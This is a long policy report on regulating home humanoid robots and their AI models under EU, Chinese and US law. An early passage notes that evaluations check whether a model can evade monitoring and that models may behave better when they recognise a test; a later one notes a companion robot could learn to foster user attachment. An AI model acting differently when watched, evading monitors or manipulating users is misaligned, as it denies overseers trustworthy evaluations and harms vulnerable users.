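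A limit on loss would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before its more capable o3. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876 against 0.902, but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of general capability, while o3 scored 149. 机器之心 reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Loss might be an especially poor guide to the capability of robot models, because small models now reason well but recall few facts, which makes text harder to predict and so raises their loss.

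Kaplan would combine tests of the finished model with checks on whether it can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. These tests could catch a capable model that took little compute to train. But they cost more than counting training operations, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Of the four Claude models Anthropic compared, Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness of being tested. None of the proposed measures involves a robot's body, so a small VLA could score close to zero on all of them and still control an arm strong enough to hurt someone.

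A rule for derived models would apply to smaller models that get their capabilities from larger ones. It might require any company that distils a covered model to pass on that model's safety test results and repeat the tests that matter for the new use. New York's abandoned clause shows that a legislature can write such a rule, but enforcing it would depend on knowing which models were trained on the outputs of which others. A developer with permission to distil a model could keep records, but one that secretly copied answers from a rival's service would have good reason not to, and a regulator might find it hard to prove where the smaller model's abilities came from.

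Rules can also apply to the robot as a product. A safety authority could require every home humanoid to pass the same stopping and refusal tests, regardless of who trained its model or whether the training took 10²² or 10²⁶ operations. This approach is best suited to preventing accidents, because they depend on the robot's weight, strength and surroundings as much as on its model. It gives a regulator much less control over a model published separately from any robot, because anyone could install that model in a home-built robot that never goes on sale.

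## What must a robot maker show before selling in Europe?

The maker of a home humanoid has to show that the robot meets the European Union's safety requirements, but it will usually check this itself. An outside body has to examine a machine-learning system only if the system performs a safety function and its behaviour can evolve. A company could therefore sell a humanoid in Europe without any outsider testing whether its vision-language-action model (VLA) will do something dangerous, such as putting a screwdriver in a toaster.

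A robot maker must show that its robot meets EU rules through a check called a conformity assessment. Once the robot passes, the maker signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, and can then sell the robot throughout the EU. The rules come from several laws that take effect on different dates.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: duty to report exploited flaws and severe incidents |
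| 9 December 2026 | Product Liability Directive, for products placed on the market after that date |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act: most other duties |
| 2 August 2028 | Latest date for new AI requirements in machinery law |

### Is a home humanoid machinery?

The main safety law for robots is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a directive from 2006. It covers powered assemblies of linked parts, at least one of which moves, and so includes humanoids. It excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if they fall under the EU's laws on low-voltage or radio equipment. *9th Ordinance to the Product Safety Act*, a guide from Germany's federal occupational safety institute (BAuA), describes a similar exclusion in the 2006 directive.

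The Regulation does not define "household appliance". A maker could argue that a robot that washes dishes and folds towels is an appliance, like a robot vacuum. A regulator could reply that a machine that can attempt almost any job is more than an appliance, and that the Regulation has rules written for autonomous machines that share a space with people. The regulator's argument seems stronger for a 70-kilogram humanoid, but the wording leaves room for doubt.

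If the maker won that argument, the robot would still have to meet the safety requirements of the radio-equipment and general consumer-safety laws, but not the Machinery Regulation's specific rules on autonomous behaviour. A humanoid sold to factories is clearly machinery, and the rest of this section assumes that the home humanoid is too.

### What the machinery rules require

The maker must first assess the robot's risks, including misuse that results from "readily predictable human behaviour" and hazards that could arise as the robot's behaviour evolves in ways the maker intends. It must then remove hazards through design where it can, protect people from those that remain, and warn users about any risk that is left.

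Extra rules apply to autonomous machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic". Their control systems must keep them within a defined task and movement space, and must record data on safety decisions. People must also be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

It is unclear whether a VLA is self-evolving. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (Mahler, 2024) associates the term with robots that learn from experience, for example by finding better ways around obstacles. On that reading, a VLA whose parameters stay fixed after training would not be self-evolving. But Mahler also notes that the EU justified its stricter rules by the opacity of such systems and their dependence on data, which are just as much a problem with a fixed VLA. The ordinary meaning of "self-evolving" favours the narrower reading, though a cautious maker would follow the stricter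 rules anyway.

According to Mahler, a separate rule requires autonomous mobile machines either to stay in a specified zone or to detect obstacles. A hospital could keep a transport robot in the pharmacy wing, where trained staff work, but a robot in the public corridors would have to detect people, as would a humanoid in a home. The Regulation also provides for a human supervisor who can stop an autonomous machine remotely, which would not be possible with an offline robot. Mahler finds that the Regulation does not specify when a machine needs a supervisor.

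The rules on stopping are awkward for a robot that falls over without power. After a normal stop, the machine must cut power to its motors. The European Union also allows an "operational stop", which leaves the power on as long as the machine monitors and maintains the stop. That would suit a humanoid that has to keep its balance. An emergency stop must not create additional risks and may trigger protective movements, so the robot could kneel before stopping.

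Power failure is harder to deal with. A machine must be stable enough not to fall, and an interruption of its power supply must not create a hazard. A two-legged robot whose battery fails mid-step can hardly meet either requirement. If the state of the art does not permit a machine to meet an objective, the Regulation requires its maker only to come as close as possible. A reserve battery that lets the robot kneel might be close enough, but the Regulation does not settle the question.

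### How standards fill in the law

Technical standards supply much of the missing detail, such as how to calculate a safe distance or test an emergency stop. If the EU lists a standard in its Official Journal as a harmonised standard, a product that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Publication by ISO, the international standards organisation, does not have this effect by itself. A maker can choose a different solution, but then has to show that this solution meets the requirements.

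Three ISO standards are particularly relevant to humanoids.

| Standard | Robots covered | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots and the systems built around them | Published in 2025 |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care and other service robots | First edition 2014; Perlo and colleagues cite a 2025 edition |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that balance actively | Working draft in 2025 |

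None of these standards fully fits a home humanoid. ISO 10218 applies to industrial settings, where an employer can train staff and put up barriers. ISO 13482 is closest to the robot's intended use, and Perlo and colleagues note that it emphasises reliable sensors and checking decisions with more than one kind of sensor. ISO 25785-1 is meant to address the fail-passive gap that the Siemens team described, but it covers industrial robots and is still a draft, so following it gives a maker no presumption of compliance. The maker of a home humanoid would have to combine ideas from all three and provide its own justification for the result.

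### Who checks the robot

For most machines, the manufacturer tests the product, compiles the technical documents and declares that it meets the Regulation's requirements. Outside evaluators test only certain categories of machine, although Perlo and colleagues describe them as testing machines in general.

The European Union requires a third-party assessment for six categories of product, including vehicle lifts. Two of them cover safety components and built-in systems that use machine learning to perform safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A notified body, an independent organisation designated by an EU country, carries out the assessment. It can examine a sample, approve and monitor the maker's quality system, or check every unit. If the learning system is built into the robot, the notified body has to assess only that system.

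The maker's design therefore largely determines who checks the robot. Suppose one humanoid detects when a person is too close, and triggers a protective stop, using a model that keeps learning. A notified body would have to assess that model. Another humanoid uses the same VLA for chores, but a distance sensor and a fixed program trigger its stop. Its maker could assess the whole robot without a notified body.

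The fixed program is probably the better design, because engineers can analyse how it fails, and the law is right to make that choice easier. But no outside body would assess how well either humanoid's VLA makes decisions.

A maker has a reason not to describe the VLA's refusals as a safety feature. If it relied on them to prevent injuries, the VLA would have a safety function and might need a third-party assessment. If it presented them as a convenience, it would have a better case for doing the assessment itself, although the danger to the household would be the same.

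National authorities can ask to see the technical documents, which the maker must keep for at least ten years. They can also demand source code if they need it to check compliance. The Regulation defines source code as something people can read and understand. But most of a VLA's behaviour depends on its parameters, which an inspector can't read that way, so the inspector would learn more by testing the robot.

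### How the AI Act now treats machinery

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, changed how the AI Act applies to machines. Without this change, a machine with high-risk AI would have had to meet the requirements of both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. Now only a few parts of the AI Act apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery, including the rule that determines which systems are high-risk.

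The European Commission must add the main AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers from the EU's legislators. These acts must reflect the AI Act's requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. They must also cover quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's own requirements begin for high-risk AI in other products, such as toys and lifts.

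AI in a product is high-risk if the product requires a third-party conformity assessment and the AI is either a safety component or a product in its own right. Safety components include those that perform a safety function and those whose failure endangers people or property. The 2026 amendment kept both categories and specified that a component performs a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property.

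The text published in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as convenience, automation or user assistance. The exclusion doesn't apply if the AI's failure would endanger health and safety.

A VLA that controls a robot carrying a pan of boiling water should count as a safety component, because someone could be scalded if it failed. This holds even though it doesn't perform a safety function, since its purpose is to do a chore rather than to reduce risk. The amendment's introductory recitals put more weight on the purpose the provider intends, and a maker might cite them to argue for a narrower reading. Recitals can help a court interpret a law but can't override its articles.

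Even under the new definition, the VLA would be high-risk only if the robot also required a third-party assessment. The humanoid with the fixed stop program probably wouldn't require one. The Commission's new requirements would then not apply to its VLA, because they cover only high-risk AI.

The AI Act can also apply to other software on the robot. Mahler gives the example of a program that recognises workers' emotions, which the Act generally bans at work whether it runs on a robot or a laptop. The developer of a general-purpose model still has its own duties under the Act.

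Before selling a robot, a maker may want to test it in volunteers' homes. The amendment lets EU countries allow real-world tests of high-risk AI in machinery. A country that allows these tests must adopt a framework for them, and the maker must agree on a test plan with the authorities.

### Security before and after the sale

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to products with digital elements that can connect, directly or indirectly, to another device or a network. It would therefore cover a robot that works offline but receives updates through a cable. From December 2027, the robot's maker must assess security risks, sell it without known exploitable flaws, and deal with new flaws during a support period. That period must last at least five years, unless people are likely to use the robot for less time.

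Manufacturers already have to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. The DJI vacuum flaw might not have triggered this duty, because the engineer who found it reported it and no attacker is known to have used it. The Act's main rules would still have required DJI to fix it.

The Machinery Regulation adds security requirements. A robot's control system must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard, and the robot must collect evidence of changes to its software. Losing a wireless connection must not lead to a hazardous situation, so a robot that depends on a remote planner would need a safe way to abandon a task.

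### What an injured person has to prove

The Product Liability Directive governs compensation after an accident, so a maker does not have to show compliance with it before selling a robot. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person can claim against the robot's maker and, if the VLA was defective, against the company that supplied it as a component.

A person claiming compensation must prove that they suffered damage, that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. They do not have to prove that anyone was negligent. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must also consider the effects of the product's ability to learn or acquire new features after the sale.

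Few people could find a defect in a model with billions of parameters, so the directive makes claims easier to prove. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose that evidence, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. If proof is still excessively difficult because of technical complexity, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

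If a humanoid threw a pan at a visitor, the malfunction would be obvious. If it gave a child a bottle of cleaning fluid because it misunderstood a request, every part might have worked as designed. The family would have to argue that people are entitled to expect a home robot to recognise the danger. A court could order the maker to disclose its test results on similar requests, which would be valuable evidence.

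The maker also remains liable for defects that its updates introduce, and for failing to supply updates needed to keep the robot safe. It may avoid liability if the owner did not install an update that would have prevented the accident. Developers who release open-source software outside any commercial activity are not liable under the directive, but a company that builds the software into its robot can be.

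### Certifying a machine with no fixed list of tasks

A humanoid's movement space is fairly easy to define, because the maker can give the robot a map of the home and use a conventional program to keep it indoors. Its tasks are much harder to define. Mahler points out that users often decide what a robot does and where, and that a software update or a new hand may let it do more tasks.

If the maker defined the task as "household chores", the limit would exclude very little, and the risk assessment would have to cover a very wide range of situations. Suppose a home contains 300 kinds of object. They form 44,850 pairs, and testing the robot on each pair for ten minutes would take about 7,500 hours. That leaves out combinations of three objects, different rooms and the many ways people can phrase a request.

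The maker could instead list 20 approved chores. The robot would then have to recognise when a request was not on the list, which again depends on its AI's judgment. "Clear the table" might be an approved chore, but the table could have a lit candle or someone's medicine on it.

Perlo and colleagues contrast this with self-driving cars, which usually stay on roads. They consider it unrealistic to expect consumer-safety laboratories that test materials and locking mechanisms to also evaluate embodied AI. They also found few suitable benchmarks and no clear answer on which regulator should be responsible. Google's ASIMOV tests and Robocurve's trials now provide some methods, but the Machinery Regulation does not require makers to use them.

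### When an update changes the robot

A robot can receive a new VLA after it has passed its conformity assessment. Under the Machinery Regulation, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the duties of a manufacturer, including a new conformity assessment. But the definition covers only changes that the original manufacturer did not foresee or plan. The manufacturer's own planned update would not count, even if it let the robot attempt many new tasks, as 1X's January update was meant to do for NEO.

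The maker still faces limits on what software it can install. Its original risk assessment must cover the changes in behaviour that it foresees and intends. Robots that it sells with the new software must themselves meet the requirements. If the maker has reason to believe that robots already in people's homes no longer comply, it must correct, withdraw or recall them. But no one else has to confirm that an update is safe if the maker assessed the robot on its own.

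Changes by other companies can also escape the rules. A modification is substantial only if it creates or increases a risk in a way that requires certain physical or protective measures, such as a new guard linked to the safety controls or extra protection against falling. If a company retrained the VLA, the robot might mix dangerous cleaning products, but no guard would prevent that, so it is doubtful whether the retraining would count as substantial. Private owners who modify their robots for their own use do not become manufacturers, even if the modification is substantial.

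The duty to keep the robot correctable at all times is also unclear. Perlo and colleagues ask whether correcting a robot means stepping in while it acts or sending it a new model, and whether the user, the government or a private body should do this. A stop button would satisfy a modest reading of the duty, but no offline robot could meet a requirement to accept remote updates at any moment.

### How long to keep the records

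The EU's Machinery Regulation requires records to be kept for one year, and its AI Act requires at least six months. Perlo and colleagues call these rules contradictory, but a maker can comply with both by keeping everything for a year. The rules differ more in what the maker has to record.

| Rule | What to record | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, autonomous self-evolving machines | How safety software reached its decisions | One year |
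| Machinery Regulation, control systems generally | Interventions and versions of safety software uploaded after sale | Five years |
| AI Act, high-risk AI | Events during operation | At least six months |

Mahler warns that the difference between "events" and "decisions" could cause practical difficulties. If the records identify people, data-protection law also limits storage to what is necessary, which may conflict with the record-keeping requirements. The 2026 amendment requires the Commission to bring the AI Act's record-keeping rule into machinery law, which gives it a chance to align these requirements.

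The one-year rule may be too short, because an injured person generally has three years to start a claim under the Product Liability Directive, and the maker could lawfully delete the data before the claim begins. The rule also covers only software that performs safety functions, so a VLA's decision to put the screwdriver in the toaster might never be recorded.

### Did the 2026 amendment weaken protection?

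The amendment's official justification is that applying both laws to the same machine could create overlaps, and that a single set of machinery rules would be simpler. Before the change, Mahler had found overlapping requirements for human oversight and record-keeping. The two laws also used different terms for similar technologies, which could raise costs. A small robot company would benefit from working through one list of requirements instead of two.

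However, a recital in the same EU regulation undercuts this case by stating that the AI Act complements product laws "without duplicating them" and already lets companies combine their risk and quality checks. If so, better guidance might have solved much of the problem without moving machinery out of the Act's main regime.

The EU also promised a level of protection consistent with the AI Act before anyone had written the new rules. The move will not create a gap if the Commission meets the August 2028 deadline, because the AI Act's own rules for products start that day. If the Commission is late, high-risk AI in a lift could face stricter rules than high-risk AI in a humanoid robot.

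Some of the AI Act's duties may disappear even if the Commission is on time. The Act requires a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing what information and technical access it will provide. The Commission does not have to copy that duty into machinery law, so a robot maker that buys a VLA would have to negotiate for the access it may need to test the model properly. The Commission also does not have to copy the duties for organisations that use high-risk AI, such as a care home that uses a humanoid.

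Protection against discrimination could also be lost. The AI Act protects fundamental rights as well as safety, while the Commission's power to add requirements to the Machinery Regulation covers health and safety. The Commission must take the AI Act's wider aims into account, but it may struggle to address a robot that helps some people more slowly than others unless the delay endangers them.

The amendment therefore probably removes some duplication but also weakens the duties on model suppliers and users. It makes less difference to the humanoid with a fixed stop program and a VLA that does not learn in use. That robot probably would not have been covered by the AI Act's high-risk rules even before the amendment, because it did not need a third-party assessment.

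## How do China and the United States regulate these robots?

China is writing rules on how humanoids move, handle data and interact emotionally with people, but most are still voluntary or in draft. The main US rule written for mobile robots blocks new foreign-made models because officials fear spying, sabotage and dependence on foreign suppliers. Neither country's robot rules limit the capabilities of the AI in domestically made robots.

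### China's plan for standards

On 28 February 2026, a committee under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) released a standard system for humanoid robots and embodied AI. A standard system is a plan of the standards an industry needs, so it places no duties on robot makers by itself. More than 120 research institutions, companies and industrial users helped develop China's system, according to Xinhua's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026).

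The system's six parts are basic common standards, "brain-like and intelligent computing", limbs and components, complete machines, applications, and safety and ethics. The computing part covers the robot's AI, including its training data and how developers train and deploy the models. It refers to a "brain" and a "cerebellum", which in Chinese robotics usually mean the planner and the movement controller.

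The safety part includes limits on force and a "minimum risk condition", a safe state that the robot must adopt when it loses its connection or meets an unfamiliar situation. Robotics and Automation News (2026) lists freezing in place and slowly lowering the arms as examples, but a humanoid could still fall while doing either.

In August, MIIT published a draft guideline for expanding the system, with a target of at least 100 key standards by 2028, according to RTHK's *China moots at least 100 standards for humanoid robots* (2026). Xinhua reported that the draft includes a method for grading humanoids by capability. A regulator could later attach stricter duties to the higher grades, but the draft does not do so.

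The measures published since February differ in legal force.

| Measure | Date | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard system | Released 28 February 2026 | A plan, with no duties of its own |
| First six national humanoid standards | Apply from 1 April 2027 | Final but voluntary |
| Identity codes for all robots | Proposed 6 November 2026 | Draft |
| Ethics guidelines for robot research and development | Issued 30 November 2026 | Final, but recommendations |
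| Nine mandatory humanoid standards, including one on ethics | Proposed 2 December 2026 | Awaiting approval to start work |
| Export licences for certain legged robots and related technology | Apply from 29 December 2026 | Binding |

### The first six standards

China's market regulator published the first six national standards for humanoid robots in October 2026. RFID世界网's *首批六项人形机器人国标发布* (2026) describes them as recommended standards, so companies can choose whether to follow them. Five set technical requirements, and the sixth covers a simulated test environment where robots from different makers can attempt the same tasks.

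Many of the requirements are minimum levels of performance. A robot should pick up rigid objects with one arm at least 90 per cent of the time, and soft or fragile ones at least 85 per cent of the time. It should walk at 1 metre a second or more on flat ground and update its estimate of its own posture at least 200 times a second. In Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), E Lei, whose organisation led the drafting of the part on movement, called such figures a floor rather than a ceiling. A more capable robot would therefore meet the standards more easily.

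One figure does restrict the robot, which should move at no more than 0.5 metres a second when close to people. Beijing Daily calls this a safety red line but also describes it as a recommended maximum.

The limit would make collisions much gentler, because a 70-kilogram robot has about 9 joules of kinetic energy at 0.5 metres a second, compared with 35 joules at 1 metre a second. The distance the robot has to keep from people would shrink less, from about 2.4 metres to 2.1, based on the stopping times from the Siemens test cell. The limit would not make a fall any less dangerous.

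The decision-making standard requires at least 95 per cent accuracy in extracting and combining information. The figures Beijing Daily reports measure whether a robot can do a job, but not whether it refuses a dangerous one.

### Ethics guidelines for developers

China's Ministry of Science and Technology issued its ethics guidelines for intelligent robots on 30 November 2026. Their five principles cover human well-being, safety and human oversight, privacy, fairness, and responsibility. Much of the wording sounds mandatory, but El Comercio's *China lanzará ley para limitar el “acompañamiento emocional excesivo” de robots humanoides* describes the guidelines as recommendations.

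China's ethics guidelines for intelligent robots come closer than any of its other robot measures to dealing with what the AI can do. Under the guidelines, a robot's degree of autonomy should help determine its risk grade and how closely people supervise it, according to IT之家's *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发，明确以人为本等 5 项基本原则*. Robots that keep learning, or that adapt their own strategies, need a dedicated supervision system that defines which decisions they may make alone and when a person has to confirm an action.

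The guidelines also recommend that developers carry out a new risk assessment after a major update, an increase in autonomy or a change in how people use the robot, and that they repeat the ethics review if necessary. The EU's machinery rules don't require a new conformity assessment for an update that the maker planned. The Chinese guidelines are therefore stricter on this point, but they are only recommendations.

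China's guidelines require that people be able to pause, adjust or terminate the robot, and that it remain under effective human supervision at all times, according to Global Times' *China issues ethical guidelines for intelligent robot R&D to promote responsible innovation*. A stop button could satisfy the first requirement on an offline robot. The supervision requirement is harder to meet if nobody is in the room, and it is unclear from the accounts of the guidelines whether a remote connection is necessary.

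Developers of companion robots should assess the risk that users become attached and find it hard to stop using the robot. They should not design the system to prolong use or strengthen attachment. An auditor could check compliance with this rule more easily than with a general ban on manipulation, by examining what the developer rewarded during training. A robot could still learn to encourage attachment if, for example, its training rewarded high satisfaction ratings from lonely users.

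### The proposed mandatory ethics standard

MIIT's proposal would go further because it would bind manufacturers. Global Times (2026) lists the main requirements:

- Each robot has a unique, tamper-proof identifier.
- The robot identifies itself as a robot for as long as it is switched on.
- The user explicitly confirms any intimate physical contact in advance.
- The user can turn off the robot's emotional mode with one touch.
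- The maker encrypts biometric data, such as face or voice records, and the data on the robot is irreversibly erased when it is scrapped.

The standard would also restrict "excessive" emotional companionship and bar robots from encouraging emotional dependence. Some of this will be hard to define. A care robot that washes an elderly person has to touch them intimately every day. The drafters will have to decide whether one confirmation is enough and who can give it for someone with dementia. Constant self-identification matters little for a bare metal humanoid but more for one built to resemble a person.

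The same package includes planned standards on logging, electrical and mechanical safety, chargers and sensitive data, according to ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026). If a robot has to delete its data within a set time, this could hinder accident investigations, so the drafters will need an exception for records of an injury.

None of these standards exists yet. MIIT's *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026) asks for comments between 3 and 9 December on whether to begin the nine projects. ABC Color reports an 18-month drafting period. If MIIT approved the projects in December 2026, the texts would be due around mid-2028, and makers might then get more time to comply.

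Humanoid makers including UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot are helping to draft the ethics standard. They know which controls are practical but have a commercial interest in light requirements. Cheung (2025) argues in *New Military–Civil Fusion Body for PRC Robotics Ecosystem* that MIIT is using humanoid standards to build in security requirements and state control, including by mandating Chinese encryption. Common security rules could make flaws like those in Unitree's robots rarer, but they could also give the state more influence over the machines.

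### Identity codes

China has started giving humanoids identity codes. IT之家 reported that by May 2026 a national platform had registered more than 28,000 humanoids from over 100 companies. MIIT's November draft would extend the codes to all kinds of robots, including factory arms. Each code would identify the manufacturer, the product and the individual machine.

The coding format comes from a standard that would normally be voluntary, but the November draft regulation would make it binding in practice by requiring companies to use it. China could make parts of the six performance standards compulsory in the same way.

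Identity codes would help an investigator trace a robot that injured someone and find others from the same batch. They would be less useful for finding out what AI the robot was running, unless the rules also required a record of its software. If an owner replaced the robot's model with an altered open-weight one, the code on the body would stay the same.

In July 2026, China also introduced three sets of measures on AI ethics, AI agents and human-like AI, according to *China's new AI rules* (Zhao, 2026). These are not specific to robots, although the rules on human-like AI could plausibly apply to a humanoid that chats with its owner.

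### What China's export licences cover

From 29 December 2026, exporters will need a licence to send certain legged robots abroad. A complete robot will need one if it meets any one of several criteria, such as weighing at least 80 kilograms with batteries, having a top speed of at least 20 kilometres an hour, or communicating by radio or satellite. The speed and range thresholds are somewhat higher for robots with wheels on their legs.

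Most humanoids fall outside this rule. A note in the official text, reproduced in IT之家's *商务部、海关总署对部分腿式机器人相关物项实施出口管制，12 月 29 日起实施* (2026), excludes one- and two-legged robots that cannot be joined together to form a controlled machine. The hardware rule therefore mainly affects robots with more legs, such as robot dogs. The government says it controls these items because they have military uses, such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal.

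The rules on software and technology are much broader, because they apply to items designed for any legged robot. The software includes operating systems, simulators and systems for training models. The technologies include dexterous hands, task decision-making and methods for coordinating many robots.

A Chinese company could therefore ship an ordinary humanoid without a hardware licence but need a licence to give a foreign partner the design of the robot's hands. It is less clear whether the operating system already installed in the humanoid would need a licence. The list doesn't name trained model weights, although some of its technology categories might cover information about how a model works.

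Reuters' *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology* suggests that China may want to use its near-monopoly in many robotics supply chains as leverage. That would fit a rule that restricts exports of the knowledge needed to build humanoids but leaves exports of finished ones largely unrestricted. The commerce ministry says it will approve applications that comply with the rules. The controls do not affect robots that Chinese companies sell in China.

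### What the US robot listing covers

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates devices that emit radio waves, which include most electronics. A new device usually needs the FCC's authorisation before anyone can import, market or sell it in the United States. Equipment on the FCC's Covered List can't get that authorisation, so the FCC can use the list to keep a product off the market for reasons unrelated to radio interference.

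In notice DA 26-786, issued on 28 July 2026, the FCC added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to the list. It acted on a finding by a group of national security agencies, because it cannot add equipment on its own initiative. According to the FCC (2026), the agencies warned that foreign robots could be used to watch Americans or could be taken over remotely.

Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) sets out the definition's requirements, all of which a device has to meet. The device has to move on the ground and work at a distance from its operator, using commands, sensor data or both. It has to weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any docking station. It also needs a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits a second, and software that controls functions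 such as movement or data collection. The software can run on board or remotely, and the definition expressly includes AI model weights.

The table applies the definition to several foreign-made machines.

| Machine | On the Covered List? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid with Wi-Fi | Yes | Meets every part of the definition |
| Robot vacuum and dock weighing 5 kg, with Wi-Fi | Yes | Heavy enough and connected |
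| Warehouse vehicle that follows a fixed route | Possibly | Following a fixed route does not exempt it |
| Fixed factory arm | No | Specific exclusion |
| Driverless taxi | No | Exclusion for connected vehicles |
| Humanoid with no network connection | Probably not | Lacks a required part |

The definition requires little autonomy. The FCC has confirmed that the definition may cover warehouse vehicles that follow predefined paths, according to Crowell's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices*.

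As the last row shows, a humanoid whose AI runs entirely on board could escape the listing if it had no network hardware at all. The definition is most likely to miss this kind of robot, which would also be the hardest for its developer to monitor. Few makers are likely to build one, because a wired connection for updates also counts if it is fast enough.

### Where a robot is made

The listing depends on where a robot is produced, not on its maker's nationality, so a robot that an American company builds in Mexico counts as foreign-produced.

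The test comes from the Buy American rules for government purchases. The robot generally has to be manufactured in the United States, and American components have to make up more than 65 per cent of its component costs. That share rises to 75 per cent in 2029, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026). Suppose an American-built humanoid contains $20,000 of components, including $14,000 of American ones. Its American share would be 70 per cent, so it would pass in 2028 but fail in 2029.

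Morgan Lewis notes that the Buy American rules usually waive the component test for goods that are commercially available off the shelf. A mass-market home robot assembled in the United States might therefore qualify even if most of its parts were foreign, which would weaken the rule considerably.

The origin of the AI also seems to matter little under the test. An open-weight model costs nothing to download, so an American-made humanoid could probably run a Chinese model without counting as foreign-produced. If someone had tampered with that model, assembling the robot in the United States would offer no protection.

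### Approvals, existing models and updates

A foreign producer has until 1 January 2028 to apply to the Department of War, the current name for the Defense Department, for a conditional approval, which can cover one robot or a whole class. The applicant must disclose its owners, the origin of its components and software, and a schedule for moving production to the United States. The review covers national security and manufacturing plans but does not require a test of whether the robot can stop safely or refuse a dangerous request.

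Companies may continue to import and sell models that the FCC authorised before the listing, and people who own foreign robots may keep using them, according to the FCC's fact sheet. If a maker changes a physical component that contains logic, such as a processor, the robot counts as a new model, according to the testing company Nemko. A maker that gave an authorised humanoid a computer with more memory could therefore lose permission to sell it.

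Until at least 1 January 2029, the FCC will still allow software updates to authorised robot models if they fix security flaws, reduce harm to consumers or keep the robot working. A new VLA that lets a robot attempt many more chores may not qualify. If the FCC lets the permission expire, owners could also stop getting security fixes, which would make their robots easier to hijack.

### Does origin predict security?

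The national security finding is based partly on a real security failure. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) describes someone gaining remote access to as many as 7,000 foreign-made robots in American homes. The incident appears to have involved the flaw in DJI's robot vacuums, but those were spread across 24 countries, so only some can have been in the United States.

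An American manufacturer could make the same mistake. Vermeer and colleagues worry that manufacturers could misuse their own updates, which is a stronger argument for an origin rule because a foreign government may be able to force a company to do so.

That argument does not explain why the rule also covers robots from allied countries, but industrial policy probably does. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots* supports the listing and predicts that it will create a protected market in which American makers can compete. Protection might eventually lead to secure American robots, but the listing does not require them to be secure.

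### Bills in Congress

The FCC's listing does not restrict federal purchases, and several bills would. The others concern imports or national strategy.

| Bill | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act, H.R. 9129 | Review humanoids and four-legged robots from adversary countries for the Covered List | Introduced in the House in June 2026 |
| GUARD Act, section 163 of the annual defence bill | Stop the Pentagon buying humanoids from adversary countries | Passed by the House on 22 July 2026 |
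| American Security Robotics Act | Restrict federal purchases of ground robots from adversary countries | Introduced in 2026 |
| National Commission on Robotics Act | Create a commission to advise on competitiveness | Introduced in the House in February 2026 and the Senate in June |

The two GUARD Acts have different full names and purposes. Under H.R. 9129, any relevant robot that the security agencies had not reviewed within a year would go on the Covered List automatically, according to Ripon Advance's *GUARD Act offered by Moolenaar, Obernolte targets robot imports* (2026). Eight weeks after the sponsors announced this bill, the FCC's listing made much of it unnecessary by blocking new foreign models from every country. The GUARD Act in the defence bill is narrower and, according to Cleary Trade Watch, may have limited effect because the Pentagon already faces other purchasing restrictions.

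The proposed commission would study supply chains, the workforce and foreign competition, according to *Effort to establish a National Commission on Robotics advances in Congress* (Demaitre, 2026). Its listed topics don't include accidents or the behaviour of a robot's AI. A Senate bill, S. 3275, would stop the federal government from acquiring AI-equipped humanoids from companies that supply the militaries of China, Iran, North Korea or Russia (Demaitre, 2026). None of these bills would set a safety standard for American-made robots.

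### Safety law that already applies

In the United States, general workplace safety law covers some robot accidents. The Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to protect workers from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA, the agency that enforces the Act, also has general rules on guarding machinery and isolating its power during maintenance, but it has no standard specifically for robots.

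The word "recognised" matters for a robot that can attempt almost any task. Employers know that a heavy moving arm can crush someone, but it would be harder to show that an employer should have known that a particular VLA might mix two cleaning products. Published tests such as RoboHarm could help, because an employer can hardly call a hazard unknown after researchers have demonstrated it.

The U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek a recall of a home robot if a defect creates a substantial risk of injury. A company generally has to report such a defect within 24 hours of learning about it. But the commission doesn't approve most products before they go on sale, so it would usually learn about a dangerous humanoid from the maker's report or after an accident.

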